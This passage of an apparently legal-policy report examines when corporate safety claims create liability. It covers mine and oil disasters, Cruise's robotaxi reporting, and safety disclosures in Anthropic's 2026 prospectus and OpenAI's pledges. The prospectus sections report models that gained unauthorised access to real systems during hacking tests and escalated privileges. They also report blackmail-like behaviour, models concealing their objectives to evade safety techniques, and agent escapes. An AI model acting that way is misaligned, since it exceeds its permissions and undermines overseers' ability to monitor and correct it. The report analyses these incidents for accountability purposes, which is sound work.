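| BP was making "good progress" on the Baker panel's recommendations | The new disaster closely resembled earlier ones, and a presidential commission found no systematic analysis behind key decisions on the rig | Actionable |
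| BP could recover about 491,721 barrels of spilled oil a day in the Gulf of Mexico | The well leaked about 60,000 barrels a day, and BP was recovering only 15,000 after seven weeks; its response plan named a dead man as its wildlife expert | Actionable |
| OMS would ensure a "consistently high standard worldwide" | BP followed stricter drilling rules only in countries that required them | Too vague; BP had not promised identical rules everywhere |

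The court called general claims of progress "too squishy", quoting an earlier case. Claims of progress on the panel's recommendations were different because investors could compare BP's conduct with a published list. The court also gave weight to repetition, because a company that keeps telling investors it is carrying out reforms is doing more than promising reform. Investors will reasonably conclude that the reforms are under way.

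The investors then made a stronger argument, about the scope of OMS. According to Ellison (2013), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, BP's chief executive had said that OMS governed "every BP project, site, operation and facility", but a committee of executives had approved a version that covered only operations BP owned and ran. In early 2010, contractors owned the rigs, including Deepwater Horizon, at six of the seven wells BP was working on in the Gulf. Claims over OMS statements from February 2009 onwards were still in the case when the investors asked to sue as a class. An AI developer would create a similar gap if it described its monitoring as company-wide but did not monitor models under test.

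### Loss causation

Besides proving that BP's statements were false, investors had to prove loss causation, meaning that the falsehoods caused their losses. A share price can fall because a company lied about its safety or because an accident will be expensive to clean up, but securities law compensates investors only for the loss caused by the lie.

Investors usually try to prove loss causation either by pointing to a corrective disclosure, which is news that reveals the truth and lowers the price, or by arguing that the company hid a risk and that the price fell when the risk materialised. Massey's shares fell 11.4% the day after the explosion, from $54.69 to $48.45, and kept falling as reports of its violations spread. Berger accepted both arguments at that early stage, treating the explosion as the hidden risk materialising.

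BP's investors had less success with the second argument, that those who bought shares before the spill should recover the whole fall in price it caused. The trial judge refused to let them sue as a class, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. Higginbotham (2015), in *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C.*, explained why with a hypothetical example in which the true risk of a major spill was 2% but BP had made it look like 0.5%. A pension fund that never accepts a risk above 1% would not have bought the shares, so it might fairly claim its entire loss. A fund willing to take more risk might have bought them anyway at a slightly lower price.

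The two kinds of fund would be owed very different damages. Suppose the shares cost $60 and a spill would halve their value. A 2% risk of a spill should lower the price by 60 cents and a 0.5% risk by 15 cents, so the bolder fund overpaid by 45 cents a share. Paying it the full $30 would give it about 67 times what it overpaid. The investors' expert had no way to separate the two kinds of fund, so the court could not calculate damages for everyone at once.

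The investors' theory also undermined their claim to have relied on BP's statements. The presumption of reliance assumes that investors trust the market price, but these investors were arguing that some of them would have refused the shares at any price because of the risk. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2014) had also faulted the expert's model, which assumed that BP's statements inflated the price by the same amount throughout the period and so did not show that repeating them had any additional effect.

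The investors asked to try again with a different calculation, but the courts refused, and in May 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Mealey's (2016). The Fifth Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in California or New York. But if other courts follow it, investors who sue as a class over an understated risk of an AI catastrophe might recover only a few cents a share, even if the catastrophe happens and the shares become almost worthless.

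People who bought BP shares during the spill had an easier case. BP had publicly estimated the leak at about 5,000 barrels a day while its internal estimates were much higher. Investors could measure how far the share price fell each time a higher official estimate came out. The Fifth Circuit let this class proceed, and BP settled with it for $175 million in 2016. BP had already agreed in 2012 to pay the SEC $525 million over its public estimates.

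According to Mondaq, the trial court held that another group, Americans who had bought BP shares on foreign exchanges, could not sue under this part of US securities law.

### Cruise's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first public statements left out the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

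California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in November the company recalled all 950 of its cars. Cruise later agreed to three penalties for withholding or misreporting what had happened:

- $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration
- a $500,000 criminal fine, in an agreement with the Justice Department in which Cruise admitted filing a false report

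The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million in a separate settlement.

The investors' suit also covers what Cruise said before the collision. Its chief executive had described cars operating with "the human out of the loop". In November 2023, *The New York Times* reported that remote staff had to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar ruled that investors could sue over the phrase because a reasonable investor might take it to mean that the cars needed no human input, according to Alston & Bird (2025). But she dismissed claims over "fully driverless", which was true in the sense that nobody sat behind the wheel.

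Kumar also found it plausible that Cruise and its co-founder had misdirected investors after the collision "to cover up the truth", according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025). She initially let investors sue GM as well over statements that Cruise's technology was ready for a commercial taxi service. In February 2026, she dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers because they had not made those statements themselves, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss.

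The case against Cruise continues, and investors do not appear to have been paid anything. In 2026, they asked for permission to sue as a class. Cruise responded that the lead plaintiffs lack standing, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*, presumably because they bought GM's shares and not Cruise's. In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected a suit by investors in one company over statements that another company had made about itself before the two merged. A similar rule could prevent Microsoft's shareholders from suing OpenAI over its safety claims, even though Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

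### Why some safety talk counted as fact

Massey's claim to put safety first and BP's claim that safety was its top priority were nearly identical, but only Massey's investors could sue over theirs. Berger tested Massey's slogan against the company's record of deaths, citations and penalties. The Houston court looked for a benchmark in the statement itself, and among BP's claims of progress it found one only in those that referred to the reforms after Texas City. Plaintiffs therefore cannot count on other judges to treat a slogan as Berger did. In a case over a 2018 fire at a Peabody Energy mine in Australia, the U.S. District Court (2022) in Manhattan dismissed the company's general statements before the fire as "vague expressions of enthusiasm or puffery".

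A claim that a programme is already in place can be specific enough without a number. For example, whether BP's Operating Management System covered contractors' rigs was a question of fact. The phrase about Cruise's cars also described present operations, and Cruise did not dispute that people were involved in running them.

Massey and BP both kept repeating their safety assurances because earlier deaths had worried investors. That concern makes it harder for a company to argue later that investors did not care about safety. But it does not make an empty slogan specific enough to be true or false, and the Houston court still rejected most of BP's statements as grounds for a claim.

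### Who pays and who benefits

A common objection to these suits is that they come after the harm and compensate the wrong people. None of Massey's $265 million settlement with investors went to the miners' families as victims. A separate settlement of the criminal investigation was worth $209 million, according to Coal Age. It included $46.5 million for victims, with $1.5 million going to the family of each dead miner and to each of two injured survivors. Families also settled their own lawsuits.

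Shareholders also bear much of the cost. Alpha Natural Resources, a rival that had bought Massey in 2011, expected its insurers to cover about $70 million of the investor settlement, leaving Alpha to pay $195 million. Alpha had paid for Massey mostly with its own shares, so Massey investors who still held Alpha shares were partly paying themselves. The law professor John Coffee argued in 2006 that this is typical. An investor with a broad portfolio will receive money from some settlements and help pay for others, while the lawyers collect fees from each.

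Defenders reply that the threat of a suit discourages companies from lying, and there is some evidence for this. After a 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling made these suits harder to bring, companies in the region misreported their accounts more often, according to a 2018 study by Justin Hopkins. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed people in the insurance industry for a 2010 book, found that insurers did little to monitor the companies whose settlements they paid for. Executives may worry less about a suit if an insurer will pay.

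Damage to a company's reputation can be a stronger deterrent than legal penalties. Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues found in 2008 that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much from damaged reputations as from legal penalties. But Karpoff had also studied companies that broke environmental laws, and they lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them. Investors seem to punish a company much more for cheating them than for harming other people. If they react to AI accidents in the same way, the size of the legal penalty will matter more as a deterrent.

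The suits can also reveal internal documents, but often only after others have uncovered the main facts. To get past the motion to dismiss, Massey's investors relied heavily on testimony to Congress and the regulator's records, while BP's investors used executives' testimony from separate litigation over the spill. Massey's investors later obtained internal evidence, but the case settled before they could present it at trial.

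Massey's history also gives reason to doubt that shareholder suits prevent accidents. After the 2006 fire, a settlement that followed a shareholder suit required the company to report to shareholders every year on worker safety and to give the board reports that included outside auditors' findings. Massey then published the false injury rates in its new social responsibility reports.

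## Anthropic's share offering and liability for its prospectus

The investors in Massey and BP sued under Rule 10b-5, so they had to show that the companies had lied or been reckless. Someone who buys shares in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, can sometimes recover her losses even if the company made an honest mistake. Two major American AI developers held IPOs in 2026, so they now face this stricter liability for what they told investors about safety.

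SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public first, in June, and raised $75 billion in what was then the largest IPO, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Anthropic had filed a confidential draft of its registration statement with the SEC at the start of June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It made the statement public on 26 October, and the SEC declared the final version effective on 18 November. When the offering closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion.

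### What changes when a developer goes public

Even before Anthropic went public, Rule 10b-5 made it liable for any fraud in its private fundraising, including the $65 billion it raised in May 2026. But each investor suing under that rule would have had to prove scienter and her own reliance on a false statement.

Section 11 of the Securities Act removes the first requirement and, for early buyers, the second. A buyer can sue if the registration statement contained a material misstatement on the day it took effect, and the company has almost no defence except that the buyer already knew the truth. Early buyers don't have to show that they relied on the misstatement, so they don't need the presumption that Goldman's shareholders lost. Buyers must show reliance if they bought after the company published an earnings statement covering at least a year after the registration took effect, but they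 can do so without having read the registration statement. The chief executive and others who signed the registration statement can also be liable, as can every director and every underwriter (the banks that sell the shares to the public).

Section 11 also makes silence riskier. Under Rule 10b-5, a company usually isn't liable for saying nothing about a subject. But a registration statement must include certain information, such as the main factors that make the investment risky, and under Section 11 the company can be liable for leaving out material facts it should have included. A developer that knew about a serious escape and left it out could be liable even if every sentence in the document was true.

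Section 12(a)(2) of the same act covers both the prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to buyers, and what sellers say aloud to promote the offering. Suppose an executive falsely tells fund managers at a sales presentation that outside experts have approved the company's newest model. If the claim isn't in the registration statement, Section 11 doesn't apply, but Section 12(a)(2) might. A buyer who wins can return her shares and get her money back with interest. The seller can avoid liability by proving that it could not have discovered the error with reasonable care.

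Anthropic must also now publish regular reports, certified by its chief executive and finance chief. These reports matter because Section 11 covers only the registration statement as it stood on 18 November 2026. If Anthropic abandons a testing practice in 2027, that does not make the registration statement false in hindsight. An annual report that still described the practice would be a new misstatement, but investors would have to sue over it under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter. They could at least sue as a class, since the shares now trade on a public market.

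### What a false statement could cost

Under Section 11, a buyer's loss is normally the price she paid minus the value of the shares when the suit is filed. If she sold before the suit, her sale price replaces that value. Any amount she paid above the offering price doesn't count. If Anthropic offered its shares at $83 and they were worth $60 when an investor sued, someone who had paid $83 could claim $23 a share. Someone who had paid $100 on the stock exchange could also claim only $23, and someone who had paid $70 could claim $10.

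If all 1.127 billion shares qualified at $23 each, the total would be about $25.9 billion. The real figure would almost certainly be much lower, partly because the company doesn't have to pay for losses that its misstatement did not cause. The company must prove that something else caused those losses, whereas under Rule 10b-5 investors must prove that the misstatement caused their loss.

Anthropic could point to many other causes for a fall in its share price. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) lists among the company's financial risks hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments for computing power, some of which it must pay for regardless of demand. The company is also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which has designated it a supply-chain risk. If bad news on either subject came to light in the same month as a false safety claim, economists for both sides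 would argue over how much of the fall each had caused.

The table shows how quickly the total could shrink. The deductions are invented.

| Step | Loss per share | Shares that qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the whole fall from $83 to $60 | $23 | 1,127 million | $25.9 billion |
| Subtract $10 for a fall in AI shares generally | $13 | 1,127 million | $14.7 billion |
| Subtract $7 for unrelated news about Anthropic | $6 | 1,127 million | $6.8 billion |
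| Count only half the shares, because the other owners cannot trace theirs | $6 | 563.5 million | $3.4 billion |

Even the last figure is more than 3,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

### Tracing the shares

The last row of the table reflects a rule the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Slack had listed its shares in 2019 without a conventional offering. Its existing owners could sell 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones on the exchange from the first day. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares and sued under Section 11, but he could not show which kind he had bought. The Court held unanimously that Section 11 protects only people who bought shares registered under the registration statement they say is false.

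Tracing is easier after a conventional IPO like Anthropic's, at least at first. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for several months, so during that time nearly every share on the exchange comes from the offering. Once they start selling, their shares mix with those from the offering, and because brokers hold shares in bulk electronic accounts, nobody can tell where a particular one came from. A high probability that a share came from the offering isn't enough. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by an investor who had bought when more than 99% of the shares on the market were registered.

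Anthropic has a second source of unregistered shares. Alongside the IPO, it sold 313 million non-voting Class N shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for about $26 billion. These companies cannot sue under Section 11, so more than a fifth of the shares sold that week never had its protection. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares will generally convert into ordinary Class A shares when their owners sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. They will then be indistinguishable from the registered shares.

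Tracing could be a particular problem in a case about safety, because outsiders may take years to find out that a company skipped a test. Most shareholders could probably trace their shares if the truth came out in January 2027, but if it came out in 2029, only those who had bought early and kept their shares would have a good claim. Investors also have to sue within a year of when they should have discovered the misstatement, and no later than three years after the offering, so the final deadline is in November 2029.

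### What the banks and directors have to check

Unlike the company, directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. Courts expect them to do more than question management. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a judge held that the underwriters for a builder of bowling alleys had failed this test because they accepted management's answers without checking contracts and minutes that would have shown some of those answers to be false. After the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in an accounting scandal, banks that had underwritten its bonds paid about $6 billion to settle with investors.

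This defence gives people outside the company a strong financial reason to check its safety claims before the public relies on them. If a draft prospectus says that staff test every model before release, the underwriters' lawyers should ask for the test report on each model. Anthropic's two lead underwriters were Goldman Sachs, which spent thirteen years defending its own statements about ethics, and Morgan Stanley.

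The investigation is unlikely to go deep, though. Bankers and lawyers can confirm that a report exists and that the dates match, but few could tell whether the tests were any good. The assessors in the Facebook case had the same limitation. The underwriters also earn their fees only if the offering goes ahead.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's warnings to investors are unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the company's 335-page prospectus. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages. Mills calls Anthropic's the "wildest IPO risk factors in history".

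The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, had nearly the opposite reaction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The two views are compatible, because a prospectus can contain more alarming sentences than any before it and still understate what the company's staff believe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges concern about catastrophe "within our organization", and that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

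The factual claims, which cover how Anthropic works and what has gone wrong, matter more for liability. The filing describes how a team analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking abilities, Mills reports. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information.

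The table sorts the main passages that these writers quote or describe, along with two from the cover page.

| Passage | Type | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The Frontier Red Team analyses hacking-related abilities before each release | Fact about current practice | Anthropic had released a model without the analysis |
| A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the models | Fact about current practice | The committee existed only on paper |
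| Four models gained unauthorised access to real systems | Fact about the past | Anthropic knew of a fifth by 18 November |
| Anthropic found no evidence that those models tried to evade oversight | Fact about an investigation | Staff had found such evidence, or had hardly looked |
| AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail | Fact about the past | The behaviour was much more common or serious than the filing implied |
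| The trust that elects most directors is "intended to operate" independently, with "financially disinterested trustees" | Mostly fact, softened by "intended" | A trustee had a financial stake in the company |
| Assessments may lead Anthropic to delay, restrict or withhold a model | Possible future conduct | Executives had privately ruled out delays |
| Its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" | Warning | The ability had already declined |
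| AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Warning | Very little |
| Anthropic's corporate structure reflects its "commitment" to AI safety | Aspiration | Probably nothing, because it is close to puffery |

The statement in the first row is firmer than some of what Anthropic tells the public. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, which allows that it may not yet meet all of them. The filing describes an analysis before each release, so a single exception would make that description false. The exception would not necessarily be material, because investors might not care about a missing report on a small model that was no better at hacking than its predecessor. They would probably care if the report was missing for the company's most capable model.

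"No evidence" in the fourth row is also a stronger claim than it looks. Under *Omnicare*, a company's formal statement to investors can mislead if it omits how little the company did to reach its conclusion. Anthropic would need to show that it had properly reviewed the models' records.

### Warning about something that has already happened

Under *Harman*, a warning does not protect a prediction if what it warns of has already happened. Such a warning can also be misleading itself. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, explained how in two decisions. Both are about Rule 10b-5, but courts apply much the same reasoning to registration statements.

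The first concerned Google's parent company, Alphabet. In early 2018, Google discovered a fault in its social network, Google+, that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers for about three years. Its lawyers warned senior executives in a memo that disclosing the fault would attract regulators' attention and comparisons with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, which warned that privacy problems could damage the business, had not materially changed. In 2021, the court let investors sue because they could reasonably have concluded that no such problem had occurred. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

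Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that people could gain improper access to users' data and that this could harm its business. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica had misused such data, but argued that the warning was accurate because the misuse had not yet harmed its business when it filed the report. A divided Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2023. It held that a company can mislead investors by calling an event hypothetical after it has occurred, even if nobody yet knows what the event will cost. The Supreme Court heard arguments in the case in November 2024, then dismissed it without deciding it.

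Other courts are less strict. In a 2015 case against Yum Brands, which owns KFC, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that warnings are about the future, not about whether a risk has already materialised. But investors know that companies have better information than they do, so they are likely to read "could" as "has not yet". The court's view still has some appeal, because a reader knows that a list of risks isn't a history of the company.

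Anthropic's lawyers seem to have drafted the filing with the Ninth Circuit's rule in mind. It states the four break-ins and the blackmail-like behaviour as facts. Nolan quotes its more general warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The stated facts protect that warning because an investor who reads both knows that smaller incidents have already occurred.

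The passage on measuring alignment is probably more exposed to liability. According to Nolan, Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". If Anthropic's researchers had already concluded by 18 November that they understood the newest model less well than its predecessor, "may decline" would present something that had already happened as a possibility, as Facebook's warning did. The researchers' internal messages would be the obvious evidence.

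Mills quotes a similar warning, that models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A plaintiff would have to show that this had already happened with a particular model. Developers often admit that their tests are out of date, so the plaintiff might succeed, but Anthropic could reply that how well safety measures keep up with abilities is a matter of degree.

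### How a warning protects a company that drops its pledge

The more carefully a company explains in its prospectus that it can abandon a safety pledge, the less investors can do if it does. Suppose a company writes, "We will pause training if a model becomes too dangerous, but our board may change this policy at any time." If the board drops the policy a year later, an investor can't complain that she was misled, because the company told her this might happen. If the company had left out the warning, she could at least argue that it had concealed how weak the promise was.

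Congress did not extend the 1995 law's protection for forward-looking statements to IPOs, but judges had already developed a similar rule, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. In 1993, a federal appeals court applied it to the prospectus for bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus said that the borrowers believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also warned that the casino had no operating history and might not earn enough. The court dismissed the bondholders' suit because the warnings were specific enough to make the optimistic prediction immaterial.

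Anthropic has left itself wide room to change course. Sharma reports that the filing describes decisions to develop and release models as "case by case". That wording is hard to violate because it doesn't commit the company to any particular decision. On its website, Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which once contained the pause pledge, a "voluntary framework". Four versions of the policy, 3.1 to 3.4, took effect between April and July 2026. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. An investor who read all this could hardly claim to be surprised if the company revised the policy again or refused to pause.

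Such warnings do have some value, because the public can learn from them how little a pledge is worth, which people would not learn from a confident blog post. Customers and lawmakers can then ask for a firmer commitment.

Warnings also protect the company only when it makes statements about the future. They would not protect Anthropic if it falsely stated that it analyses every model before release, or if executives had dropped a pledge before 18 November without announcing it.

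A warning to investors would also give Anthropic little protection under consumer law, because hardly anyone choosing a chatbot reads a prospectus. If Anthropic advertised a firm promise to customers while telling investors it might drop it, an enforcer could use the prospectus as evidence that the company knew the advertisement was too strong.

In its filing, Anthropic warns that its own statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Less than three weeks after the company published the filing, the four nonprofits used Amodei's public warnings in their suit. Section 11 counters the temptation to say less, because omitting a serious known risk can be as expensive as misdescribing it.

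Chakravorti's main complaint is that the prospectus treats harms only as costs to Anthropic. Securities law largely requires this. A section on bioweapons has to tell investors how an attack might affect their shares, and it discusses victims mainly because they might sue.

### SpaceX's ban on class actions

Strict liability is of little use to small investors if they cannot sue together. An investor who lost $23 on each of 100 Anthropic shares would have a claim for $2,300, which is less than a securities lawyer charges for a day's work.

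SpaceX has tried to stop its shareholders from bringing class actions. The SEC had long discouraged companies from forcing shareholders into arbitration, but in September 2025 it announced that such a clause would no longer hold up an offering. SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains how its bylaws work:

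- Shareholders must first take every dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024.
- Only federal courts can hear claims under Rule 10b-5, so the Texas court has to turn them away. They then go to arbitration.
- Claims under Sections 11 and 12(a)(2) stay in the Texas court, because state courts can hear them.
- Shareholders cannot sue as a class in either place, and the ban also protects the underwriters.

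If more than three shareholders bring similar claims to arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait. The result of the first case shows what the others are probably worth but does not bind anyone else.

Manesh thinks the ban on class actions is more likely to survive in arbitration, where federal arbitration law supports it. In the Texas court, SpaceX would have to overcome a provision of the Securities Act that voids waivers of the Act's protections. A class action over a false safety claim in SpaceX's registration statement may therefore have better prospects than one over a later fraud. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* are certain someone will challenge the scheme, and warn that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

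Anthropic would find it harder to copy SpaceX, a Texas company, because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, which prohibits companies from forcing shareholders to arbitrate disputes about internal corporate matters. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that a company could argue that federal arbitration law overrides this ban, but no court has settled the question. The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) explains that Delaware's highest court allowed a milder restriction in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), letting companies require that Securities Act claims go to federal court. This prevents investors from suing over the same prospectus in several state courts at once, but they can still sue as a class.

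Shareholders who want to enforce Anthropic's safety governance directly face a different obstacle. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, is supposed to help balance profit against the public interest. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Ten percent of the shares sold in the IPO would have cost about $9.4 billion, and counting earlier investors' voting shares would make the required stake more expensive. For almost all other shareholders, claiming that the prospectus misdescribed the trust is more realistic than claiming that the trustees failed to do their job.

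By early December 2026, Anthropic's shares had been trading for barely two weeks, and investors rarely sue under Section 11 until bad news has lowered the share price. A prospectus from OpenAI could give investors more grounds for a claim. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on an OpenAI listing. OpenAI's lawyers would have to decide how to describe the attack on Hugging Face and the more than 80 losses of control that California says the company has admitted. After the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, they could not safely describe an escape by its agents as only a possibility.

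## What the cases share and how they apply to AI safety pledges

Few safety pledges appear in a prospectus, so anyone who wants to enforce one will usually have to rely on other laws. The table compares the main cases under those laws.

| Case | Kind of statement | Audience | Plaintiff | Proof of falsity | Defence that mattered most | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Privacy settings and promises | Users | FTC, then the Justice Department | How the apps and settings worked | None tested, because Facebook settled | Twenty-year order, then $5 billion and a stricter order |
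| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | Consumers | FTC | No testing behind the claim | None tested, because DoNotPay settled | Order and $193,000 |
| Nike | Wages and factory conditions | Shoppers, universities, newspapers | An activist | Never tested | First Amendment (failed in California) | $1.5 million to a labour group |
| Coca-Cola | Packaging goals | Consumers | An environmental group | Not yet tested | Mere aspiration (failed on appeal) | None yet |
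| Meta in New Mexico | Assurances about child safety | Parents and the public | State attorney general | Meta's own estimate of harassment | Meta had admitted its filters were imperfect (failed) | $375 million in penalties |
| OpenAI in California | Assurances about testing | Users and the public | State attorney general | Escapes and admitted losses of control | Not yet decided | None yet |
| Goldman Sachs | General claims about ethics and conflicts | Investors | Shareholders | The SEC's complaint | No effect on the share price (succeeded) | None for shareholders |
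| Massey | Injury rates | Investors | Shareholders | Massey's corrected figures | The truth was already public (undecided) | $265 million |
| BP | Progress on reforms; size of the spill | Investors | Shareholders | A published list of reforms; internal estimates | The lie did not cause the whole loss (succeeded for earlier buyers) | $175 million to those who bought during the spill |

Of the companies that paid, only Meta did so because of a verdict, and it plans to appeal. The others settled, which shows what they would pay to avoid a trial but not how a court would have ruled.

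In most of the successful cases, the plaintiff could compare a fairly definite statement with a record, usually the company's own. Nike is an exception because it settled before anyone had established whether its claims were true. The audience also had an obvious reason to care, as parents did about harassment and Massey's investors did about miners' deaths. Goldman's shareholders had plenty of evidence of misconduct, but the bank's statements were too general for that evidence to contradict directly.

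This pattern partly reflects which cases lawyers choose to bring. A false safety claim may never reach a court if no leaked memo or public accident exposes it.

### Where the routes differ

The FTC or a state can win a case over a false claim about testing even if the company made it sincerely but carelessly. Buyers in a share offering can also win if the claim was in the registration statement, but other investors must prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness. Public enforcers do not have to show that anyone lost money, while private plaintiffs usually do.

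The people a pledge is supposed to protect rarely receive the money from these cases. Penalties go to governments and damages to shareholders, as the families of Massey's miners found. Someone who might die in an AI-assisted attack generally has no claim over a broken pledge before the attack, and her family would probably sue over the attack itself afterwards.

Damages also leave a company free to make no promise next time. To control future conduct, an enforcer needs a court order, a settlement or an agreement like the one OpenAI signed with California. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the developers can rewrite those frameworks.

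### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the 20% would be spread over four years and that it expected "many teams to contribute".

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, based on six sources, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all of the 20% in the last year.

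The promise was also for 20% of a fixed amount, the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that amount was 100 units, so OpenAI promised 20. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, 2% of the new total would be enough. The best-known figure, that the team received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, therefore doesn't prove a breach by itself. Kahn's sources are more damaging because they said the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. Even so, OpenAI could try to count work by other teams, and it has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

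The best evidence of insincerity comes from a *New Yorker* article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained about the shortage, the chief technology officer reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI's executives believed that in July 2023, the promise was false when they made it. But the remark came later and may have been hindsight.

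Few customers would have chosen ChatGPT because of this promise. Researchers are the most likely to have relied on it, because the announcement was also a job advertisement. Leike called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Supreme Court let a man sue an employer that had allegedly lured him from New York to Los Angeles with false promises about pay and job security. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job to join OpenAI's team could make a similar claim if she could show that the company never intended to provide the chips.

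Investors have probably missed the deadline to sue under Rule 10b-5. They normally have two years from when they discovered the fraud or should have discovered it, and Kahn's article appeared in May 2024.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 19 September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic expected some of the policy's requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". It also wrote that the commitments mainly concerned internal testing and development and did not change its existing products, which would make a consumer claim harder.

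The promise had an exception that became broader over time. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version to include the promise, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

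Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

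Williams and Freund give another of the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict promise can therefore lead a developer to evaluate its own models less honestly.

Critics say Anthropic oversold the promise. According to Williams and Freund, many people thought it was binding and the company did not correct them. Some critics say Anthropic employees told them privately that the policy would bind the company. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they think it is better to admit a promise is unrealistic than to leave one in place that the company won't follow.

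The footnote would probably protect Anthropic against a claim based on the policy alone, since the specialists who read such documents tend to read the footnotes. It would help less if salespeople or recruiters had described the promise as unconditional. Investors who bought shares privately while the promise was in force would struggle to show a loss, because the company's value has risen so much since.

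### The Seoul commitments

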